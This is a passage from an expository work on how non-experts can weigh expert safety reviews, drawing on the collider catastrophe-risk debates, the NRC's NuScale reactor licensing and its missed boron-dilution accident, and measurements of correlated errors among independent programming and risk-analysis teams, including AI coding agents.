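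After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven authors removed the reassuring descriptions and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the start of RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no effort to seek approval again, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

Kent took his own standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people to one in a million per year. Scaled to the world's population, that limit becomes about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would make it far stricter. Álvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of people on Earth. Others suggested accepting any risk well below that of a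 giant asteroid impact, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He admitted that there was no consensus on the limit, and wanted it agreed before an experiment was proposed, with people who had no stake in the experiment taking part.

Jaffe and colleagues replied that theory alone was enough. They argued that several separate theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong for a disaster to happen, and that a contrived assumption that defeats the Moon argument does not make strangelets any more likely. They added that no experiment could pass a safety review if critics were free to change the laws of physics at will. This is a reasonable position, and Kent allowed that it might be defensible, but Brookhaven had presented a different argument to the public. The theoretical argument is also harder for an outsider to check, because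 only a specialist can judge whether strange matter would have a positive charge, whereas anyone can divide 2 × 10¹¹ by 10²⁸.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Giddings's suggestion meant CERN needed a new answer about black holes for its next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2003 a panel of six scientists, one of them from CERN, said that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once through the radiation Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had ever observed this radiation. A year later William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the idea, wrote with a colleague that whether the radiation existed was still an open question. He told a reporter that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN wanted a stronger case.

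CERN commissioned another review in 2007 and had the result by the following spring. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins with cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, while the LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth and a billion times on the Sun.

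As with strangelets, speed spoils the comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay. The authors therefore stacked up several arguments:

- Black holes should evaporate. Apart from Hawking's theory, anything that two particles can merge to form should be able to decay back into them.
- If black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. That would stop them inside the Earth or the Sun, which have survived.
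- If they were stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still stop them, because these burnt-out stars are extremely dense. The black holes would then have eaten the stars long ago, yet astronomers can see old ones.

The last argument came from a long paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also one of the five reviewers. They found that a black hole would need billions of years to threaten the Earth if space and time had seven or more dimensions. With five dimensions, the minimum was only 300,000 years, so they needed evidence from stars. Many neutron stars were unsuitable because their magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays too much. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the argument rested mainly on eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field.

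The 2008 review still includes evaporation and adds arguments that work without it, so Johnson is too harsh here when he accuses CERN of quietly abandoning each argument once critics had weakened it. His criticism of the wording is more convincing. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance". The review changed this to no conceivable danger, and CERN's scientific policy committee then wrote that the work excluded any possibility of danger.

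For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use results from RHIC. It had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same model fitted the mix of particles from both copper and gold collisions. The particles' speeds were spread at least as widely as the Brookhaven authors had assumed. These measurements supported two of the assumptions behind the Moon argument, but they concerned known particles and came from the machine whose safety had been in question.

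The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that, under a different model, black holes could destroy the Earth but not white dwarfs, and that very small ones might pass through those stars. Giddings and Mangano disputed his first objection within 19 days and did not mention the second. The physicists whose model he had used later published a paper arguing that the LHC was safe.

Plaga also proposed raising the LHC's energy gradually, a form of staged approval. This would help only if problems could be detected early, and a slowly growing black hole could go unnoticed for years. John Ellis, the first-named author of the CERN review, nevertheless told colleagues that a few weeks of operation would show that the review was right.

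### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what a reader should conclude from a very small reported risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The result is

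10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

"Probing the Improbable" supports its estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw with evidence from other fields. A statistical study of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. The supernova argument has about thirty steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it fails somewhere.

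This argument had a flaw, and so did the Moon argument. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even in a universe where planets are often destroyed, every observer would live on one that had survived. Using a model of when planets form, they calculated a new limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion still held. Their point also means that the safe running of both colliders since then proves little, because nobody would be alive to record a disaster.

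Ord and colleagues answer several objections to their method. One is that uncertainty is as likely to lower a risk estimate as to raise it. They reply that when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Another is that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so as dropping it. The method also applies to their own paper, but even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

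They also deny that the remaining doubt makes the task hopeless, because a second, independent argument reduces it. Suppose that each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Both then fail one time in a million, and the total risk in the example drops to

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁹.

If the second argument is flawed in half the cases where the first is, the risk drops only to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Kent warned that the collider arguments overlap, because a mistake in the theory could also undermine the limits drawn from the Moon and stars.

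"Probing the Improbable" judges the LHC safety case stronger for having several layers, but not sufficient. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper finds no good grounds for assuming so low a figure, but it acknowledges that nobody really knows what the figure should be, and the result depends heavily on it. A physicist who trusts the theory as Jaffe does would put it far lower. An outsider can use the formula to see exactly where the two sides disagree, but not to decide which is right.

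### A judge's position

Opponents of the LHC, including Wagner, asked courts to stop it. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed their case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in its host countries. When *The Black Hole Case* appeared in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

Johnson asks what a judge could do if a case got that far. The judge could not follow the physics, and every expert witness would have a personal stake, either a career in the field or a fear of being killed by a black hole. About half the world's particle physicists did research at CERN, and they all seemed to agree that the LHC was safe. Its best-known critics were a chaos theorist, a mathematician and an astrophysicist. Goldman worried about this kind of case, in which a whole field may share a bias.

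The physicists had reason to avoid disagreeing in public, though that doesn't make the safety arguments wrong. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion, and some physicists blamed public disagreement among scientists. Mangano said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting" for a chance to shut it down.

A judge might ask the experts for a probability. Mangano has spoken of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which cites Ord and colleagues, warns that such a number means little when it is far more likely than that to be wrong. Cost-benefit analysis is no more reliable. The US appeals judge Richard Posner applied it to RHIC in a 2004 book and concluded that the collider was probably not worth the risk. If the physicists were right, rejecting the collider on those grounds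 would have been a mistake.

Johnson proposes that courts examine the people and institutions as well as the physics. He suggests asking whether the theory could be defective, whether the scientific work was faulty, whether anyone was credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence affected the result. A judge would need an expert to notice that a strangelet might decay before it reached a star, but she could have caught the worst mistake in the first Brookhaven report herself by multiplying 1 in 10,000 by six billion people.

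## Questioning the proposer and recalculating selected results: reactor licensing

The collider reviewers worked from published physics, so an outsider such as Kent could check their argument. With a new reactor, the designer holds most of the evidence about safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, therefore employs engineers to question the designer, read its calculations and redo some of them. The engineers do not design a rival reactor for comparison.

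NuScale Power, a company in Portland, Oregon, put its first design through this process between 2016 and 2020. It planned small reactors of about 50 megawatts each, with up to twelve in one building. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* puts the application at 12,000 pages. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale invested more than $500 million and two million hours of work to complete it. Two million hours is about a year of full-time work for a thousand people.

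### From the first talks to the final evaluation

NuScale approached the NRC years before it applied. In 2012 it sent the agency a list of the points where its design departed from the usual ways of meeting the rules. It also submitted separate reports on new features and methods, so that the NRC could settle some of them early. The application itself arrived in January 2017, and the staff took eleven weeks to decide that it was complete enough to review. They then set a schedule of 42 months. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* gives these dates:

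| Stage | Finished |
|---|---|
| Application accepted for review | March 2017 |
| Preliminary evaluation and first written questions | April 2018 |
| Evaluation with a list of open items, and the advisory committee's review of it | July 2019 |
| Evaluation with no open items | December 2019 |
| Advisory committee's second review | July 2020 |
| Final safety evaluation | August 2020 |

Specialists in different branches reviewed the chapters in their field. When they needed something on the record, they sent NuScale a formal written question. The NRC had proposed 30 days for each answer, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that limit about 70% of the time. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) reports that many of the late answers concerned the hardest problems.

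The staff also held audits, in which they read calculations and test results that NuScale had not formally filed, often through an electronic reading room. An audit can clear up a misunderstanding faster than an exchange of letters. But the NRC may base its decision only on filed material, so after an audit the staff often ask the applicant to file something. The staff later concluded that they should sometimes have held an audit before sending questions, because it would have shown them what to ask. For simple facts, the NRC now also uses a simpler request, which asks the applicant only to confirm them.

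For some results, the staff did confirmatory analysis, which means they made their own calculations and compared them with the company's. Some of these calculations were more independent than others. In the dispute described below, the staff used hand calculations, a computer program called TRACE and, for some runs, NuScale's own model of the reactor. Running the proposer's model with different inputs can reveal that the original inputs were too optimistic, but any mistake in the model itself will carry over into the reviewer's answer.

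The NRC kept a list of 29 "highly challenging issues", some of which arose because NuScale had applied before finishing the design. It had not completed the piping, for example, and it was still testing a new type of emergency valve. The tests led to several redesigns during the review, so NuScale had to repeat analyses and the staff had to review them again. The agency still finished eleven days before its target date, but it exceeded its internal estimates of staff hours before managers noticed.

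The last reviewer before the decision was the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts that reads both the application and the staff's evaluation and reports to the NRC's commissioners. It can advise against approval but cannot block it. Its legal status dates from 1957 and, according to Nuclear News (2023), resulted partly from a dispute over Fermi-1, an unusually advanced reactor planned within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The committee had found too little evidence that the reactor would be safe there, but the NRC's predecessor issued a construction permit. Congress then made the committee's review a legal requirement.

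### How the boron problem came to light

A chain reaction continues only if enough neutrons go on to split more atoms. Boron absorbs neutrons, so reactors like NuScale's use cooling water with boron dissolved in it to help control the reaction.

In a NuScale unit, the core heats water, which rises through a central chimney called the riser. The water gives up its heat to the steam generator, then sinks through the gap around the riser, called the downcomer, and re-enters the core from below without being pumped. In some accidents, five emergency valves open and let steam escape into the steel vessel that surrounds the reactor. The steam condenses on the vessel's cold wall and flows back into the reactor as water. The design relied on this loop to cool the core for 72 hours without electricity or operator action.

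The loop also distills the water. When borated water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the condensed steam contains almost none. Within a few hours the downcomer and the space below the core fill with nearly pure water, while the boron collects in the core. The reactor remains shut down as long as the nearly pure water stays where it is, but if something pushes it into the core, the chain reaction could restart, perhaps fast enough to damage the fuel.

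Specialists already knew about this kind of accident in larger reactors. In a question to NuScale, the NRC staff had cited an old safety issue about pure water entering a core after a small leak. In October 2019 the staff held an audit in Corvallis, Oregon, on whether enough boron would stay in the core. Two months later they issued their evaluation with no open items. In it, they did not analyze what would happen to the diluted water in the downcomer through to the end of an accident.

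The advisory committee raised that problem at meetings in early 2020. It had reviewed the staff's earlier draft chapter by chapter, but in September 2019 it proposed concentrating on a few subjects that cut across the chapters, and boron dilution became one of them. On February 27, 2020, after the committee's comments, NuScale opened an internal report on how it had missed the problem.

Shanlai Lu, a reactor engineer on the NRC staff, traced the mistake to the start of the design work, when NuScale ranked the physical processes that could matter in an accident. Lu (2020) argued in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* that NuScale added boron dilution to this ranking too late, and so also left it out of the list of possible accidents, the cooling analysis and the risk model. His supervisor disagreed with him about much else but accepted that NuScale had identified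 boron dilution late.

The NRC's division of labour made the problem harder to assess. The agency later found that its reviewers did not always know how their part of the work affected the safety of the whole design. Whether pure water could reach the core depended on the emergency valves, the chemistry, the steam generator and the operators, so no single branch reviewed the whole question.

### A risk estimate with a missing accident

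NuScale had submitted a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the sequences of events that could damage the core, estimates how often each would happen, and adds up these frequencies. The total was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ damaged cores per reactor per year of operation, or about one every three billion years. The NRC's benchmark is one every ten thousand years. An outside panel of experts had reviewed the assessment.

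Boron dilution was not on the list, so the sum treated its frequency as zero. The ACRS wrote in its June 1 letter, *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), that the large margin could not be substantiated and that the committee could not reach a final conclusion on the safety of the design until NuScale had resolved the boron problem. A month later, Nieh replied for the staff in *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020) that they acknowledged the committee's view.

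Meanwhile NuScale was changing the design. It added holes in the riser to let borated water flow into the downcomer, and changed the signals that open the emergency valves. These changes worked in accidents where the valves stay closed. But once the valves open, the water level falls below the holes, and the downcomer loses its boron within hours. The operators would eventually have to refill the reactor, with no instrument to show them where the boron was. Greentech Media reported that an ACRS member, Jose March-Leuba, also complained in April that one of the changes depended on ten valves working without fail, which he called "10 single failure points".

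Lu thought the remaining danger was so serious that he refused to endorse five sections of the staff's safety evaluation. He considered what would happen if operators injected water after the emergency valves had opened. In one preliminary calculation, cold water sprayed in at the top drew pure water into the core from below, replacing all the water there in under a minute. He calculated a disturbance of about 21 dollars, the unit reactor engineers use for such disturbances. At one dollar, the reaction starts to grow too fast for any control system to follow.

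He also estimated how often this would damage a core. He assumed that an accident would open the valves at least once in a thousand years, that the reactor would be vulnerable for a third of each fuel cycle, and that the operators would make the wrong injection between once in a hundred and once in a thousand times. With the higher error rate, the frequency is

10⁻³ × 0.33 × 10⁻² = 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year,

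and with the lower one it is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. Lu's own range extends to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, which would require the valves to open about once a century. Even his lowest figure is about a thousand times NuScale's total for every other kind of accident. All of them are still below the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴, so a reviewer who looked only at the benchmark would have passed the design with or without the missing accident.

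The supervisor rejected most of this in a reply that the NRC published. The agency's research office had also found, by hand calculation, that an injection could cause a sudden surge. But the office concluded that a surge would be severe only if all of four things happened: there was a leak, the control rods failed, the emergency valves failed and operators somehow overcame that failure, and the injection rate was unusually high. The supervisor added that operating errors of this kind fell outside the chapter on accident analysis, and that the plant's future owner would write the procedures.

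Lu and his supervisor also disagreed about how evenly boron mixes above the core and how much of it leaves with the steam. NuScale assumed complete mixing. When Lu assumed that only 95% of the returning fluid mixed in, he calculated that the reactor would restart after about 20 hours with every control rod inserted. He also had test data suggesting that steam carries off twice as much boron as NuScale's formula predicted, but his supervisor replied that the test conditions did not match those in the reactor. A commissioner without a background in the subject would have had no direct way to choose between the two experts, which is the problem Goldman describes.

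NuScale had calculated that, in very small leaks, the water would never fall below the riser holes before the emergency valves opened. The staff did not accept every part of this calculation, and their own confirmatory analysis found one case where the water would fall below the holes first. That case combined a cold pool, a particular size of leak and the least favourable valve settings. The staff then relaxed another pessimistic assumption, that the most powerful control rod had jammed, and found that the reactor would stay shut down. They judged this reasonable because the combination was so unlikely. The approval therefore rested partly on a judgment of likelihood, which LA-602 had tried to avoid.

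### Approving a design in part

On July 29, 2020, the committee recommended approval. According to the ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), it found reasonable assurance that operators could run the reactor safely. It still disagreed with the staff's view that the risk model needed no update, and it asked to review the recovery procedures, the valve tests and a corrected risk model later.

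The NRC was able to approve an unfinished design because a company still needs a licence before it can build and run a plant. Normally, certifying a design settles the questions it covers, and a later applicant for a licence does not have to argue them again. The agency calls this finality, and it withheld finality from three parts of the NuScale design:

- a shield wall that NuScale had not fully designed
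- a system for sampling gas after an accident, which might let radioactive material leak out through its pipes
- the steam generator tubes, which unstable flow might wear out

Anyone who wanted to build the plant would have had to prove these parts safe in the licence application. Some committee members thought NuScale should have finished the work on the steam generator first. Others accepted the arrangement, and the committee noted that some uncertainty would remain until someone built and ran a unit.

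The committee left the boron problem to the licence stage through recommendations, which are easier to overlook than the three exclusions. That October, March-Leuba filed a memo, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020), for whoever reviewed the next application. He described three ways refilling the reactor might sweep pure water into the core, none of them fully analyzed to his knowledge. He noted that the staff had relied on two research papers that they had not presented to the committee in detail, and he wanted the risk settled before the NRC licensed any plant.

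NuScale told Greentech Media that the concern came from an extremely conservative analysis of highly improbable events. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, replied that the concern cast doubt on the reactor's main selling point, its ability to shut down safely without operator action. He and other critics also pointed out that NuScale's first customer, a group of Utah utilities, would have to resolve these questions after putting money into the project.

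A second NRC staff member objected to a different part of the design, the reactor building. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not Collapse in an Earthquake*, he called it "likely unsafe" because NuScale had not shown how much shaking the building could survive. The agency dismissed his objection in April 2021. Its director of reactor regulation said NRC policy did not require the staff to be 100 percent certain that the building would stand.

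The Utah project was cancelled in November 2023, so nobody has built the first design. The review caught one serious omission, though late, and there is no operating record to show whether it missed others.

NuScale's next design, the 77-megawatt US460, allows a partial comparison. It has riser holes at several heights and baskets of boron, which dissolves into the returning water once the emergency valves open. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) found that these changes resolved the problem, although the calculated margin against a restart was small. The staff had checked NuScale's figures with their own simulations of the flow. NuScale had also replaced the gas-sampling system with a device that removes oxygen, and limited how long the steam generator could run in the conditions that wear it out.

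Lu had proposed a passive boron supply in 2020 and thought NuScale could add one without delaying the review. His supervisor answered that no such supply was required, and that it was not the NRC's role to propose a particular design change. The baskets in the later design show that the fix was practical, though they do not prove that the first design was unsafe.

The second review was also shorter. The NRC approved the US460 in May 2025, about 22 months after accepting the application. The committee held 70% fewer meetings and wrote one letter instead of 28. Much of this reduction was possible because both groups of reviewers relied on their earlier work and examined only what had changed since the first design.

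### Too little to review: Oklo

In March 2020 another company, Oklo, applied for a licence to build and operate Aurora, a very small reactor cooled without water, in Idaho. The staff accepted the application but planned a two-step review. They would first settle a few basic matters, including the reactor's worst plausible accident and which of its parts mattered for safety, before setting a schedule for the rest.

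The review never got past the first step. In January 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's application because, after repeated requests, the NRC still lacked information about possible accidents and the classification of safety equipment. Oklo could apply again.

The NRC could not tell whether Aurora was safe, so nobody can count its decision as either a wrongful rejection or a flaw caught. A reviewer who depends on the proposer for evidence must be able to reject an application because the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise, a company could improve its chances by disclosing less. The agency might have saved both sides nearly two years by refusing to accept the application in 2020, but it would have had to recognize the gaps before asking about them.

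### A permit in stages: Kemmerer

TerraPower chose an older, two-step licensing route for its sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It first applied for a construction permit, for which the NRC reviews a preliminary design. Before the plant can run, TerraPower needs an operating licence based on the final design.

The NRC accepted the application in May 2024 and forecast a 27-month review. The staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, about eight months early, and the commissioners granted the permit in March 2026, 22 months after accepting the application. The agency had far less experience with this type of reactor than with NuScale's.

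But NuScale wanted the NRC to settle most safety questions for good, while TerraPower can leave many details for the operating licence. Staged approval gives reviewers better evidence later, when the company has completed its tests and calculations. However, the NRC will have to judge the final design after TerraPower has spent much of the money, when a serious flaw would be far more expensive and refusing a licence far harder.

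### Where the exchanges go

Some advocates of faster licensing blame delays on the back-and-forth between agency and applicant. Dave and colleagues, from Argonne and Idaho National Laboratories, examined 1,236 documents that the NRC held on NuScale and other advanced reactors in September 2025. They used a language model to label each document by type, subject and cause of delay.

Answers to NRC questions made up 69% of the documents. Structural engineering appeared in 647 documents, the flow of heat and water in 606, and risk assessment in 346. The model found no "blocking issue" in 95% of the documents. The rest involved issues that couldn't be resolved without something further, such as guidance from the NRC or data from a supplier. Dave and colleagues conclude that many formal questions are requests for clarification, which the two sides could settle through a quicker channel. They propose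 that software agents handle much of this exchange. The Department of Energy has already used AI to turn one safety document into licensing papers.

However, a count of documents does not measure effort. To estimate the cost of a review, Dave and colleagues assume 4,000 questions and sort them by difficulty:

| Type of question | Share of questions | Hours for each | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
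| Routine | 12% | 2 | 0.3% |
| Standard | 24% | 12 | 3% |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | 77% |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | 19% |

The last column follows from the other two. By these figures, routine and standard questions together take under 4% of the hours, so a faster channel for simple clarifications would save little work. Most of the projected saving comes from assuming that software could also do 53 to 80% of the labour on complex questions.

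The label "no blocking issue" means only that a document was not waiting for anyone, so a confident answer that did not account for the downcomer would also have received it.

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides, compares a projected cost of $28 million with NuScale's $500 million. But the $500 million is what NuScale spent to complete the whole application, and no change in correspondence would have avoided that expense. The paper's own estimate for handling the questions by conventional means is $89 million.

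### The eighteen-month limit

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to write rules requiring a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. The deadline may be extended only when the applicant is at fault. The order also required the agency to reduce its advisory committee to the legal minimum and to direct the committee's reviews to issues that are truly novel or noteworthy.

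The case for a limit predates the order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, argued that slow licensing would keep these reactors from arriving in time to help with climate change, and that the NRC could shorten reviews without making reactors less safe. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) asked the NRC to direct the committee towards new and safety-significant issues. In *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024), the group added that the existing process could not cope with a large number of applications, and named the preparation of the safety evaluation, which includes the committee's review, as one of three main bottlenecks. Applicants also pay for most of the agency's time, at about $318 an hour, so they pay for questions that turn out not to matter.

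The reviews of Kemmerer and the US460 give this argument some support, since both were much faster than the NuScale schedule. But each still took about 22 months to reach a decision, and neither ended in permission to operate a plant.

Since the order, the NRC has completed a new set of rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, though Dave and colleagues observe that these change what the agency reviews but not how it reviews. The NRC's *Efficiency in Motion*, a 2026 presentation, reports shorter standard schedules. The ACRS has described its own reviews that year as more streamlined and said that working in parallel with the staff lets it finish on time or early. It also found that applications still varied widely in technical detail, and that its reviews go faster when companies submit reports on unusual features before they apply.

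Lyman and the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the order because they believed it would undermine the agency's independence and make a serious accident more likely. NuScale's first review gives a concrete reason for concern. An 18-month deadline, counted from acceptance in March 2017, would have passed in September 2018. The committee raised the downcomer problem 17 months later, after the staff had closed every open item.

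A defender of the limit could fairly answer that the review was slow partly because NuScale applied too early, and that the committee might have found the problem sooner if it had looked across the chapters from the start. The agency might also have stopped the clock for NuScale's late redesigns, since those would count as the applicant's fault. But it can stop the clock only for a problem it knows about, and in September 2018 nobody had yet put this one on the list of 29.

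A firm deadline also changes how a reviewer handles a question still open near the end. The NRC could deny the application, as it did with Oklo, or approve the design and exclude the doubtful part. If it excludes more parts to save time, the 18 months will cover only the first stage of a longer review. Later reviewers will then have to resolve the remaining questions, and they will need a memo like the one March-Leuba left.

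## Second teams and how far they agree

In the first NuScale review, the NRC's advisory committee pursued a danger that the staff had not fully analysed. An official who cannot judge a plan herself may pay for a second team, hoping it will find a similar gap. The second team can check the first team's work or redo it from scratch. Either way, she then has two opinions she cannot judge, and the value of the second depends largely on how often both teams are wrong about the same things.

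### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of two teams misses a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. More generally, let p be the chance that one team misses the flaw. Let ρ be the correlation between the teams' misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the teams always miss the same things. Then

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p).

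With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both teams miss a flaw is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5%. The second team catches only about a third of the flaws the first one missed, whereas an independent team would catch 70%.

Teams that work separately can still make the same errors. Suppose that half of all flaws are obvious enough that every team finds them, and that each team has a 60% chance of missing any flaw in the other half. Each team then misses 30% of all flaws on average. Two teams working independently will both miss 36% of the hard flaws, or 18% of all flaws. Their misses have a correlation of about 0.43, which arises only because some flaws are harder to see than others. David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published a general theory of this effect for computer programs in 1985.

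A second team can also increase wrongful rejections if the official refuses any plan that either team opposes. If each team objects to 10% of sound plans, she will reject 19% of them when the teams' objections are independent, and 14.5% when their objections have a correlation of 0.5.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Measuring the correlation requires many teams, one task and a known right answer. Software engineers had a practical reason to measure it. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program for the same job, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Airbus already had two different programs controlling the slats and flaps of its A310.

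In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, which took about 48 hours of work on average. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

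Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but not once a computer has rounded the numbers. Several others tested whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so distance between the programmers did not prevent them. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer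 shared several faults with others.

Voting still helped. By Knight and Leveson's later figures, a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a group of three that voted failed about 40 times. But if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed only about 1.5 times.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, objected strongly, as did several of his former students. They called the student programmers' work casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate, and they argued a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment had come out differently. Only one pair was identical among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before acceptance.

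Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. NASA had meanwhile run the same kind of test on twenty programs from four universities, using a process close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part, and the group again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

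Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, and never said extra versions were useless. Their critics could still be right that a better process would reduce the correlation, but they had no measurements to show it. Such measurements may be impossible at the reliability aviation requires. Regulators look for no more than one critical failure in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence in that range.

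Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle will hold them when they form a long, flat triangle. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

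Voting also lowered the average number of failures here, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most groups never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures, more than the average single program, because at least two members made the same mistake and outvoted the third.

Some engineers treat disagreement as a warning instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red whenever the programs' outputs differ. An official can do the same with two expert teams. Although she cannot tell which team is right, she can hold up the plan until they explain why they disagree. This does not protect her from a mistake that both teams make.

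### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Risk analysts produce estimates, so they can disagree by a little or a lot. From 1998 to 2001, seven European teams each analysed the same ammonia store for a project called ASSURANCE. The teams included Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Bologna. The store had a refrigerated tank that could hold 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each. All the teams worked from the same documents, and they could join a single site visit and ask the staff questions.

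Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002). Every team found the most important hazards, but the teams differed enormously on how likely each accident was. The coordinators then fixed some of the inputs, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and asked for new estimates. The table shows the highest estimate of an accident's frequency divided by the lowest.

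| Accident | Teams' own inputs | Common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe carrying refrigerated ammonia breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The arm for unloading trucks breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres for the 10-inch pipe and disagreed about how much of the year it was in use. An official with no training in risk analysis could have settled much of that dispute by sending someone to measure the pipe, but she would first have needed the teams to set out their assumptions side by side. Lauridsen and colleagues admit that reporting every assumption is difficult.

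For the unloading arm, one team split the accident into four causes, including a truck moving off too early and a badly connected flange. It had failure data for only one cause, so it guessed the figures for the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the spread would shrink to a factor of about 40. But trucks do sometimes move off too early, and the other teams' estimates may have been lower because they left such causes out. If so, a majority vote would have discarded the only estimate that included them.

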